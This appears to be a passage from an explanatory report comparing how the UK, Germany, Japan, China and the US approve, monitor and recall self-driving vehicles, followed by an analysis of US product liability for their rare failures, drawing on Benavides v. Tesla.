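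When the government asked for evidence on the principles in June 2025, it said it would allow pilots of passenger services from spring 2026 and aimed to have the full Act in force in the second half of 2027. Until the principles are final, manufacturers do not know what the standard will require.

The Act is more detailed about what happens after approval. Every authorised vehicle has a company that is responsible for how it drives, and a service without a responsible person in the vehicle also needs a licensed operator. The government must monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish a yearly report. It can fine a company, order it to correct problems, or change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

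Independent inspectors can investigate an incident to find its cause without assigning blame. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give the government false safety information or to withhold information it must disclose. If a company in Britain withheld information as Cruise did after its 2023 crash, the people responsible could be prosecuted.

### Germany

Germany has allowed Level 4 vehicles on public roads since 2021, and its law requires separate approvals for the vehicle and its operating area. The Federal Motor Transport Authority first grants the vehicle an operating permit. The authority responsible under state law then checks whether the roads in the operating area suit the vehicle before approving the area. Nolte and colleagues explain that the implementing regulation covers permits for testing and operating Level 4 systems and is not a type-approval law. Level 3 systems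 get type approval under UN Regulation No. 157.

The second approval helps with local hazards that a national authority would not know about, such as an underpass that floods. It is less useful for temporary hazards, because an official who approves a route in March cannot inspect June's roadworks.

German law takes an unusual approach when a vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example when a broken-down truck blocks its lane beside a solid white line. The vehicle must stop safely and can suggest a manoeuvre to a "technical supervisor", a person who may be elsewhere. The supervisor looks at the data and decides whether to permit the manoeuvre. A human therefore makes these decisions, but the vehicle must first detect that one is needed. Either authority can withdraw its approval later.

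### Japan

Japan also uses two steps. The transport ministry approves the vehicle and the conditions in which it can drive itself. Since April 2023, running a Level 4 service has also required a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police. The commission examines the company's operating plan and consults the municipality. The company must appoint a supervisor, who can work on board or remotely, and have people who can go to the scene of a crash.

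The transport ministry's 2018 guidelines set the aim that these vehicles cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable injury crashes. The wording closely resembles that of the UN objective.

The first permit went to a small shuttle service in the town of Eiheiji, which began in May 2023 on a former railway line. Its vehicles travelled at about 12 km/h on a short fixed route, a very simple ODD. In October 2023 one of them brushed against a bicycle parked beside the path, but no one was hurt. The investigation found that the camera software had been trained on too few images of bicycles without riders. The service stopped until March 2024.

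Two approvals had not revealed that the system could miss an object as ordinary as a parked bicycle. But the service stopped after one harmless contact and restarted only after a correction. Stopping everything was easy with a few vehicles on one path, but it would be far more disruptive in a city that had come to depend on robotaxis.

### China

China's industry ministry approves vehicle types before sale, and Level 3 and 4 vehicles have so far reached the road mostly through pilots. Four ministries launched a national pilot programme in November 2023. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 cars under the programme, each for particular roads. One may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and the other at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. Robotaxis run under city permits, and the conditions vary between cities.

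A national standard will make China's requirements more uniform. GlobalAutoRegs reports that GB 44721:2026, published on 30 July 2026, covers Level 3 and 4 systems in cars, buses and trucks. It will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. China's representative told a UN meeting in January that the national rules build on the draft Global Technical Regulation with more detailed provisions.

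Under one such provision, a vehicle that cannot continue should stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, but may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The GlobalAutoRegs summary gives similar options for Level 4, depending on how severe the failure is. This is sensible for one vehicle, but in the Wuhan stoppage the danger came from the number of cars that stopped at once. If the fault left each car unable to reach the roadside, the standard might have permitted every one of those stops.

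### The regimes compared

| Rules | Who approves | Main standard | After an unforeseen failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | The authority of one country, and others recognise the approval | No unreasonable risk, and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | The manufacturer reports reportable events, and the authority that granted approval can act |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Depends on national law | The same | Depends on national law |
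| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A national authority, for the whole EU | No unreasonable risk, compared with a competently and carefully driven vehicle | National authorities can order a correction, a restriction or a recall |
| Britain's 2024 Act, not yet fully in force | The government | Acceptably safe and legal driving, with careful and competent drivers as the benchmark | Fines, orders, suspension or withdrawal, and an investigation by inspectors |
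| Germany, Level 4 | The federal authority for the vehicle, a state authority for the area | Technical requirements in the law, and a suitable operating area | Either authority can withdraw its approval |
| Japan, Level 4 | The transport ministry for the vehicle, a prefectural commission for the service | No reasonably foreseeable and preventable injury crashes, and an acceptable operating plan | The commission can suspend or cancel the permit |
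| China | The industry ministry for the vehicle type, with ministries and cities for pilots | Pilot conditions, and GB 44721 from July 2027 | Authorities can suspend the pilot or order a recall |

### What an approval cannot mean

No authority in the table can certify that a vehicle will handle every situation inside its ODD because, as Nolte and colleagues explain, developers cannot foresee every scenario on an open road. A manufacturer could compensate by making the car extremely cautious, but then it would hardly get anywhere. Nolte and colleagues warn that rules that equate safety with zero risk would leave developers unsure of their legal position or keep the technology off the road.

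In effect, an approval is a finding that the manufacturer's evidence was good enough on a certain date, for a described system in described conditions. The finding is mostly about one vehicle. A separate check of the service, as in Japan, lets an authority ask how many cars will need help at once, but doesn't guarantee that it will ask.

Supporters of the new rules reply that assessment continues after approval. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes in-service monitoring as continuous validation, which should give early warning when a vehicle responds differently from the system that passed the assessment. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.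 It expects the true test to come from experience on the road.

This is a good reply for failures that are frequent enough to appear early and mild enough to learn from. How early they appear depends on how much the vehicles drive. A large robotaxi fleet would probably meet a once-in-50-million-mile failure within months. If 10,000 private owners each used a Level 3 system for 20 miles a week, they would cover 200,000 miles a week, and the same failure would take nearly five years to appear on average. If the first occurrence kills someone, monitoring can only protect people from later ones.

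Monitoring also depends on what the manufacturer has to report. SAE International proposed that the UN guidance treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows such a risk within the declared ODD. A manufacturer could conclude that a single empty car driving into a flood does not qualify. A later proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* also includes problems "beyond expected variability or acceptable degradation", which would make that conclusion harder to defend. The broader wording is clearly better for rare failures, because an authority that waits for a high frequency will learn of them only after they have become common.

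Someone must then have the power to act on the report. At the January 2026 meeting, Switzerland asked whether authorities that accept another country's approval also have the powers that paragraph 17 of the draft Regulation No. 185 gives to approval authorities. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK replied that only the authority that granted the approval has them. On that reading, if Germany approves a car and it starts entering closed lanes in Japan, the Japanese authority would have to persuade the German one to act or use other powers.

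The 1958 treaty lets a country prohibit the sale and use of vehicles that do not conform to the approved type or to the regulation, until the manufacturer corrects them. But a car that fails in an unforeseen situation may still conform to the approved type, because that type had the same weakness. The Japanese authority would then have to show that the car poses an unreasonable risk, and a manufacturer with a good overall record would argue that it does not.

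## How does the United States oversee rare failures without prior approval?

A manufacturer in the US needs no federal approval before it sells a car. It certifies that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the federal regulator, NHTSA, can check this afterwards. None of these standards yet covers how an automated driving system drives. A company can therefore operate a car that has ordinary controls without a driver, and it doesn't have to show NHTSA first how the car behaves at a traffic light that has gone out. Some states require more, but federal oversight of a rare failure mostly begins after it has happened for the first time.

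### Self-certification in practice

NHTSA (2025) traces the system to the Safety Act of 1966, which required the agency to set minimum performance standards and left manufacturers free to choose how to meet them. The brake standard, for example, sets a stopping distance. NHTSA buys some models after they go on sale and tests them.

Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, calls this framework "elegant and effective" in Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability*, because it leaves room for new technology and keeps a safety backstop. This is a good argument for brakes, which a standard can measure, but a weaker one for an ADS. The brake standard measures how quickly a car stops once the software has decided to brake, and no standard covers that decision.

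NHTSA spent much of 2026 proposing changes to the standards for cars without human controls. The proposals all concern equipment, including wipers, tyre labels and brakes. In October the agency added lighting, including cyan lights for self-driving vehicles (Carter, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*).

### Why a driving standard is hard to write

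By law, a federal safety standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court took "objective" to mean that a test must give the same result when repeated under the same conditions, and that a pass must depend on instrument readings rather than opinions. The court sent part of an airbag standard back to NHTSA because the agency had not specified the test dummy precisely enough.

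Self-certification depends on this kind of precision. Morrison said in an interview carried by Claims Journal that a manufacturer must be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. A manufacturer cannot know this if it has never seen the test. But a surprise test would be the best way to find out how a car handles something its developers did not expect.

NHTSA could write a repeatable test for a dark traffic signal. The test would specify the junction, the approach speed and the movements of two other vehicles, and would require the car to stop and then cross without a collision. To make the test harder to train for, NHTSA could choose any speed within a set range, as its standard for automatic emergency braking already allows. It would still have to describe the situation first, because a requirement broad enough to cover every situation, such as "respond safely to unusual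 events", does not specify a test.

A statistical target, such as a death rate below the national one, would be objective but hardly practical, because a manufacturer would have to drive nearly 300 million miles without a death before it could certify its first car.

A safety case can cover events that have no test, but an assessor has to judge whether its argument is good enough, and the 1972 ruling allows little such judgment. This will make Global Technical Regulation No. 26 awkward for the US to turn into a federal standard. Congress could solve this with a new law. In July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress to require safety management systems, according to *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026), a law firm's review of the summer's events.

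### The rulemaking that began in March 2026

In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), NHTSA asked for public comment on a possible approach to the safety of automated driving systems. SEMA News reported that the agency considered it premature at the time to set standards for how well these systems drive. On 10 March 2026, NHTSA announced a rulemaking that it expects to produce one or more such standards, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

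The federal regulatory agenda lists the project as "Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Performance Assessment", RIN 2127-AM99. The first formal step is an advance notice requesting public comment on how to assess the safety of these vehicles. NHTSA expects eventually to identify "behavioral competencies", meaning driving skills, and to write objective, practicable and repeatable tests for them. It also plans to choose measurements that predict and track safety for each skill. Measuring each skill separately could reveal failures in rare situations that a good average would hide.

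The agenda scheduled the advance notice for October 2026. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) reports that NHTSA was still developing it in early September, and the agency does not appear to have published it by early December. Until it does, developers can't tell whether the list of skills will include handling closed lanes or a police officer's hand signals.

Morrison wants to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The schedule is tight because NHTSA must still publish a full proposal, consider comments and write the final rule. Some of the research may also come too late. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced A2SCEND, a three-year, $5 million project with the SAE Industry Technologies Consortia to gather data for the standards. The project started at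 the end of July 2026, so it should finish in mid-2029, about six months after the term ends.

According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety responded that the project should not replace binding federal rules. A consortium can produce a useful test, but nobody has to pass it until NHTSA or a state requires it.

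### The withdrawal of AV STEP

NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), known as AV STEP, had earlier proposed a voluntary national programme for evaluating and overseeing self-driving vehicles. Companies that joined would have reported and published more about their operations, in return for possible exemptions from equipment standards. Independent assessors were an essential part of the plan.

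NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026 because it expected few companies to join. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the main carmakers' association, which warned that the burden of reporting would probably outweigh the benefits of joining for most applicants. The National Safety Council, a safety charity, wanted a compulsory programme instead.

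Both objections concern the weak incentive to join a voluntary programme. Companies will join only if the benefits outweigh the burdens, and a company that can already put its cars on the road through self-certification gains little from outside scrutiny. The companies with the weakest evidence would have had the least reason to join.

### Crash reports

Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving an ADS or certain driver assistance systems soon after learning of them. Before that, the agency heard about such crashes from the media, the police or companies that chose to report them.

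NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and December 2025, and 787 involving Level 2 driver assistance. By July 2026, its contacts with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The count of 517 does not measure how dangerous the automated vehicles are, because it includes crashes that other drivers caused and is reported without the number of miles driven.

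In 2025 the agency stopped requiring reports on types of crash that had seldom led to follow-up or in which the automation had probably played no meaningful part. This saves staff time but makes edge cases easier to miss, since a new kind of failure may first appear as a minor crash with no obvious link to the software.

A larger gap is that the order covers only crashes. Most of the known Waymo failures in closed lanes and near school buses involved no collision, so Waymo did not have to report them under the order. NHTSA opened its school bus investigation after a media report, though the order was supposed to end reliance on such chance discoveries. The UN rules are better here because they require manufacturers to report significant occurrences as well as collisions.

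NHTSA is writing a regulation to make crash reporting permanent. For now, reporting depends on the order and, according to an NHTSA renewal notice, on periodic approval from the Office of Management and Budget to collect the information. The agency could also use the regulation to require reports of near misses and traffic violations, but companies would probably object to the extra work, as they did with AV STEP.

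### When a rare failure is a defect

NHTSA can require a recall if a vehicle violates a safety standard or has a safety-related defect. Because no safety standard covers driving behaviour, a recall over how an ADS drives nearly always depends on showing a defect. The Safety Act defines defects broadly, including defects in performance, and defines safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, death or injury.

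Most of the detail comes from two court rulings against General Motors. In the first, from 1975, wheels had broken on pickup trucks, and the company blamed owners for overloading the trucks. The court held that a vehicle has a defect if a significant number of failures occur in normal operation, including failures caused by misuse that the manufacturer could have expected. A significant number is any number that is more than trivial, which depends on how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail and how important the part is to safety.

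The second ruling, from 1977, concerned carburettors that could leak fuel and start engine fires. The court held that NHTSA did not have to wait for serious injuries if more fires were certain to happen.

Both rulings suggest that driving into a closed lane can be a defect even when nobody gets hurt. But the rulings concerned metal parts, and courts do not appear to have applied them to the driving decisions of an ADS.

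A fleet's failure rate depends on what the failures are divided by. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles in a week, meets 200 closed lanes and enters 4 of them. It has failed only once per million miles, which looks trivial, but it has failed at 2% of closed lanes. The second figure is better for judging a defect because the danger arises only where a lane is closed. It is also harder to calculate, since someone has to count the closures that the cars handled correctly.

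It is also unclear what an ADS should be compared with. The 1975 test is based on comparable parts, which suggests comparing one ADS with another. A manufacturer would usually prefer a comparison with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. But if its rivals' cars stop reliably, the human average does little to excuse a fault that the manufacturer could fix.

A single failure can also prove more when software causes it, because the whole fleet shares that software. When one wheel breaks, the others may be sound. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles after one car drove into a flood, but a company's decision to recall does not bind a court or its competitors.

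In a letter to developers dated 8 July 2026, NHTSA called interference with first responders a "functional insufficiency" rather than a rare edge case, according to Fischer. The term comes from ISO 21448. The letter sets no performance standard and is not a finding of a defect, but a developer that received it could hardly claim later that the problem was unforeseeable. Under the transportation department's September 2026 strategy, a traffic violation by a self-driving vehicle may also be evidence of a defect, Fischer notes.

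### Recall by software update

Most recalls begin with the manufacturer. Once it decides that a safety defect exists, it has five working days to tell NHTSA. If the two disagree, NHTSA can investigate, hear the manufacturer's objections and order a recall. If the manufacturer still refuses, the government has to prove the defect in court, but manufacturers rarely let a dispute go that far.

A robotaxi operator can update every vehicle in its fleet within days, whereas owners of ordinary cars have to take them to a garage for repairs, and many never do. Waymo's school bus correction reached its whole fleet in less than two weeks.

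The drawback of this speed is that NHTSA does not approve a remedy before the manufacturer installs it, so the company vouches for its own repair, much as it did for the original car. The agency can open a recall query if the problem returns, as it did with the school buses, but by then the cars have been using the new software for months. A better rule would require the company to show test results for the repaired behaviour soon after the update, especially when an earlier remedy has failed.

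A recall also does not automatically take cars off the road. Waymo chose to stop freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. If it had refused, NHTSA would have had to go through its defect procedure, whereas California could change the conditions of a permit at once.

### Zoox and exemptions with changeable terms

NHTSA has more control over vehicles that don't meet the equipment standards, because they need an exemption. On 30 July 2026, it granted Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, a two-year exemption to commercially deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year without steering wheels or pedals. This was the first such exemption for purpose-built robotaxis.

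Any terms attached to an exemption used to be fixed. Under the new approach, the exemption permanently requires the vehicles to remain under operational oversight. A separate document, the operational authorisation, sets out what they may currently do. NHTSA can replace this document when the company wants to expand or a safety problem appears. NHTSA explains that this approach lets it judge the vehicle's current abilities without predicting how the technology will change.

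This is the closest thing in federal law to a permit for driving, and it suits edge cases well. If Zoox's cars began entering closed lanes, the agency could presumably restrict them to city streets without first proving a defect. NHTSA must invite public comment on the application, but its notice describes no such step for later changes made through a new authorisation.

A Zoox vehicle faces continuing federal control because it lacks a brake pedal, while a Waymo car is not subject to it because it has a pedal, even though nobody uses it. The pedal doesn't affect how well either car handles a dark traffic signal.

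The difference may soon disappear. NHTSA says individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it updates the equipment standards. Companies would save time, but the agency would lose its power to set operating terms for new vehicles of this type. If the equipment changes take effect before a driving standard exists, federal control over how these vehicles drive will be weaker than it is now.

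### Did the Cybercab need an exemption?

Tesla's Cybercab, which was already on the streets of Austin in September 2026, also lacks a steering wheel and pedals, but Tesla apparently had no commercial exemption. Fischer mentions only one other application pending at the time, for a driverless shuttle.

Morrison has said that the standards do not require a steering wheel, although some refer to one indirectly. The brake pedal is a bigger obstacle because, as Crowell & Moring explains, the current standard requires a foot pedal for the main brakes. NHTSA's proposal of June 2026 would drop this requirement for vehicles without manual controls. *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles* (Popa, 2026) describes the proposal as easing the Cybercab's path. However, the proposal does not itself change the rule, and it suggests that the requirement currently applies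 to these vehicles.

The best counterargument is that a rule about a driver's foot makes no sense for a vehicle without a driver. Zoox relied on similar reasoning when it certified its own robotaxi in 2022. NHTSA investigated and closed the matter in August 2025 without a court ruling on the argument. The agency granted an exemption for demonstrations, and Zoox agreed to stop stating that the vehicles complied.

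The answer matters commercially because the law limits a general exemption to 2,500 vehicles a year, far too few for a mass-produced car. Duffy has asked Congress to lift such limits. The answer matters much less for edge cases, because NHTSA would still have no standard for how the Cybercab drives even if Tesla ended the dispute over the brake standard by adding a working pedal.

### California, Texas and the cities

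NHTSA regulates the vehicle, while states control licensing, registration, insurance and traffic law. The September strategy does not change this division. In practice, states decide whether a company needs permission to run driverless cars, and their rules vary widely. Washington, DC, still requires a driver in the vehicle.

California has one of the most demanding systems. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment. A company must define its operational design domain and certify that its cars will not drive themselves outside it. It also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. New rules in April 2026 expanded the requirements for data reporting and emergencies, according to the Eno Center for Transportation.

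Texas relies much more on companies' own declarations. Under a 2025 law, a company needs state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially. To get it, the company mainly has to declare that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and stop safely if the system fails, and give emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicles. The state can restrict or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. Texas also bars its cities from making their own rules for these vehicles.

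Neither California nor Texas tests cars against events that nobody has listed. The advantage of California's system is that regulators learn more before deployment and can limit one activity, such as freeway driving, without closing the whole service. Texas makes it easier to start a service, which benefits companies with good cars, but its officials may know less about a fleet when something goes wrong.

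When self-driving vehicles block streets, city officials deal with the problem but have little power over the companies that run the vehicles. In *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO) urged NHTSA to consider cities and first responders. San Francisco's mayor, fire chief and police chief backed a bill in Congress that would require a 24-hour emergency hotline and let authorities keep self-driving vehicles out of an area for up to 72 hours. The bill would also give NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how the vehicles support emergency crews.

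The federal government has responded only in part. It is updating its voluntary guidance on emergency crews and remote assistance, and in its strategy it promises to keep bringing federal, state and local officials together. The strategy also says that self-driving vehicles must work on existing roads, so cities should not have to pay for special equipment. These measures do not give cities the power to order a fleet off a street.

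Duffy wants Congress to create a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws, to avoid a patchwork of rules. Developers would benefit from one set of requirements, and states have no special expertise in software. The Eno Center for Transportation thinks federal legislation on passenger vehicles is unlikely in the current session. If Congress overrode state permits before NHTSA had a driving standard, it could remove the power with which California kept Waymo off its freeways in November.

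## What must an injured person prove against the manufacturer?

To get compensation in the US, a person injured by a driverless car usually has to sue under state law, and the main claim against the manufacturer is product liability. The person must prove that the product was defective when it left the manufacturer's control and that the defect caused the injury. Liability is nominally strict, but the usual test for a defective design comes close to requiring proof of carelessness.

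Suppose a robotaxi drives between cones into a closed freeway lane at night and breaks a road worker's legs. "Manufacturer" here means the company that both developed the ADS and runs the service. No US court appears to have decided such a case after a trial. The most detailed rulings come from a lawsuit about driver assistance.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver assistance system on. He was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph and overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road. He dropped his phone, reached down for it and ran a stop sign at a T-junction. The car hit a parked SUV, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

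According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian but did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot had locked out the driver, McGee, for inattention 23 times in three months. He often restored it by parking briefly and then driving on.

In August 2025 a jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

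Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in the summer, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

Tesla's supporters challenge both parts of the verdict. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that Florida law does not require products to be foolproof. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group, argues that punitive damages require conduct close to criminal. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages on similar facts.

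Three state attorneys general want the court to reverse the judgment against Tesla or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to just under $130 million.

### What an ordinary consumer expects

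Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way.

The ordinary consumer of a robotaxi is hard to identify. A fleet company buys the car, a passenger buys a ride, and the road worker buys nothing. Florida lets injured bystanders sue, so the worker can bring a claim, but a court would still have to decide whose expectations count. The passenger's expectations are the most natural choice, because the passenger is the member of the public who uses the product.

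The consumer expectations test suits known events, since a passenger surely expects a car to stay out of a lane closed with cones. It works badly for events that few people have thought about, such as how a robotaxi should react to an exploding manhole. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's supreme court limited the test to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience. An injured worker's lawyer would argue that everyone understands cones, while the manufacturer would argue that jurors don't understand how software weighs a cone against a truck approaching from behind.

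A company's publicity can raise consumers' expectations. In 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the car's radar would make it brake for anything dense, even an alien spaceship, and that "it actually doesn't matter what the object is." A Tesla survey in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers, about 7%, thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself. Judge Bloom cited the survey in her ruling, though 7% is a small minority if the standard is what an ordinary consumer expects.

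Consumer expectations can also fall. If enough videos show robotaxis driving through cones, ordinary consumers may come to expect it, and the consumer expectations test would then excuse the failure because it is common. This is a good reason not to rely on the test alone.

### A safer alternative design

Under Florida's other test, risk-utility, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. California law is more favorable to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull* (1978), once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

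The Benavides plaintiffs proposed restricting Autopilot to suitable roads, watching the driver with a camera, and braking for hazards outside the lane. They pointed out that General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise system to certain roads. The Chamber replied that these features were not standard in 2019, and that braking for more hazards would cause more needless braking and rear-end collisions.

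The road worker could propose that the software give cones more weight, that the car slow down near them, or that the company keep its cars off freeways at night. If the company changed its software six weeks after the crash, the new version looks like a perfect alternative design because it shows that the change was possible and roughly what it cost.

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally prevents a claimant from using a safety measure taken after the injury to prove a defect. The claimant can use the measure to show that a safer design was feasible, if the manufacturer disputes that. California's courts do not apply their version of this rule to strict liability claims. In Benavides, one of the plaintiffs' experts thought the remedy in Tesla's 2023 recall would probably have prevented the 2019 crash by suspending the driver's access to Autopilot. Tesla argued that evidence of the recall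 was inadmissible.

Rule 407 does not exclude evidence of a correction that the company released after someone else's crash but before the worker's. The worker's case would be strongest if the company had finished the correction on Monday, the crash happened on Wednesday and the car was due to get the update on Friday.

Florida law also requires courts to judge a design by the technical knowledge available "at the time of manufacture". This date is clear for a brake pedal, but a car built in 2024 may run software released much later. The release date of the version in use is the better choice, since it makes little sense to judge newer software by the knowledge of 2024, but courts have not yet settled the question.

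### Is a gap in the training data a design choice?

Suppose the company trained its neural network on thousands of examples of closed lanes in daylight but very few at night. The company will say that nobody decided to leave out the night examples. The worker can reply that people chose how to collect the data, which gaps to look for and when to stop. Those choices seem enough to make the gap part of the design, just as an engineer who never calculates the load on a bolt has still designed the bolt.

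Causation is harder to prove. The worker must show that a network trained on more night-time closures would probably have stayed out of the lane. Only the company can easily test this directly, by retraining the network and running it on the recording of the crash.

The experts in Benavides faced a milder version of this problem. One could not say whether the emergency braking had failed on its own or Autopilot had suppressed it, because the systems depended on each other in opaque ways. The judge still let the design claim go to the jury, because the experts had explained how other features made drivers complacent. The worker could not use that argument, because the vehicle had no driver.

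### Manufacturing defects

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design. A badly fitted camera on one robotaxi would qualify. The Benavides plaintiffs suggested that mistakes in developing AI software might also count, since experts had not agreed how to classify them. Judge Bloom rejected this because the plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's car differed from what Tesla intended. She explained that under Florida law, the category covers errors in making a particular product, not faults throughout a product line.

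The worker's claim would probably fail for the same reason, because every car in the fleet runs the same software. The worker could argue that if the company's written specification prohibits entering a closed lane and the trained network steers a car into one, every car in the fleet departs from its intended design. This argument fits the wording of the rule but not its purpose, which was to deal with the occasional bad unit from a sound design.

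In Florida, a claimant who can't identify the fault may still be able to prove a defect, because courts there let a jury infer one when a product malfunctions during normal operation. In August 2026 a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded in 2017, and Rabb (2026) reported in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* that the presumption had survived. The explosion was plainly a malfunction, but a robotaxi company would argue that its software ran as written and met a situation it could not handle. ISO 21448 draws the same distinction between malfunctions and the limits of a working system.

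### Warnings that nobody can use

A manufacturer must also warn of dangers that are not obvious. In Benavides, the messages on the car's screen told the driver, McGee, to keep his hands on the wheel but did not mention injury or death, so the judge treated them as instructions, not adequate warnings. The owner's manual was much clearer, but McGee had not read it, which would normally defeat the claim. The judge still left the question to the jury because the manual was available only on the car's touchscreen, and an expert said drivers had trouble finding the warnings there.

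Warnings do little in a driverless car. A passenger who reads that the car may enter closed lanes cannot steer it out of one, and the road worker never sees the notice. Road crews and the police could act on a warning, for instance by parking a truck across the closure. A court could extend the duty to warn to cover them, but it would be strange to let a company meet its obligations by telling road crews to protect themselves from its cars.

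The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla had carelessly misrepresented what Autopilot could do. Judge Bloom dismissed this claim because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said, a problem that nearly all bystanders will have.

### Foreseeability, and the second crash

Both design tests depend on what was foreseeable, and an event seems more foreseeable when it is described broadly. The worker's lawyer will call it "a closed lane", while the manufacturer will call it "a partly closed lane at night, with two cones missing and a truck close behind". Courts usually require only that the general kind of accident was foreseeable, which favours the worker.

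An injured person's argument is much simpler to make when there was an earlier incident. The Benavides plaintiffs relied on a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016. After investigating that crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that six carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not respond. The plaintiffs also had evidence about the driver, McGee, from Tesla's records of his 23 lockouts.

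A recall report is a dated, signed statement that a robotaxi company knew about a problem. If a Waymo car had hit a road worker in a closed lane in October 2026, the worker's lawyer could have started with the report Waymo filed in June. Earlier incidents can be used as evidence even if they hurt no one. Judges generally require them to be substantially similar to the crash in question, but tend to be less strict when the incidents are offered only to prove that the company had notice.

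Companies need time to correct software, so a company is not always at fault for a crash that happens the day after it learns of a hazard. But a robotaxi operator can take its cars off freeways within hours. Once it knows about a hazard there, the fact that it was still working on a fix is a weak defense unless it can explain why it kept its cars on freeways in the meantime.

### The cost-benefit test in numbers

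Risk-utility is often a comparison of costs. In a 1947 case about a barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is required if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size:

B < P × L

Suppose a fleet meets a certain hazard three times a year, and each time there is a 10% chance of an injury that costs $10 million. The expected cost is 3 × 0.10 × $10 million, or $3 million a year. If a fix costs $2 million a year and removes the hazard, the design is unreasonable without it. If the fleet met the hazard only once a year, the expected cost would be $1 million, less than the cost of the fix, and leaving it out would no longer make the design unreasonable.

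| Encounters a year | Expected cost of injuries | Is a $2 million fix worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5 million | Yes |
| 3 | $3 million | Yes |
| 2 | $2 million | The two sides are equal |
| 1 | $1 million | No |
| 1 every two years | $0.5 million | No |

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If the chance of injury is 5% instead of 10%, the expected cost of three encounters is only $1.5 million, and the fix is no longer worth it. It would be hard to tell from the fleet's record which figure is right, because the fleet would meet the hazard only 30 times in ten years, and the difference between three injuries and one or two could easily be luck.

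The cost of a fix includes its side effects. If the fix makes cars brake needlessly and causes 40 minor collisions a year at $30,000 each, its total cost is $3.2 million a year, which is more than it saves. On the other hand, if the $2 million is a single payment for software that lasts five years, the fix costs $400,000 a year and is worth it even for a hazard met once every two years.

Oddly, an acceptable design can become defective just because the company's fleet grows. If the company had a third as many cars, they would encounter the hazard once a year and it could reasonably skip the fix, even though each car would be just as dangerous.

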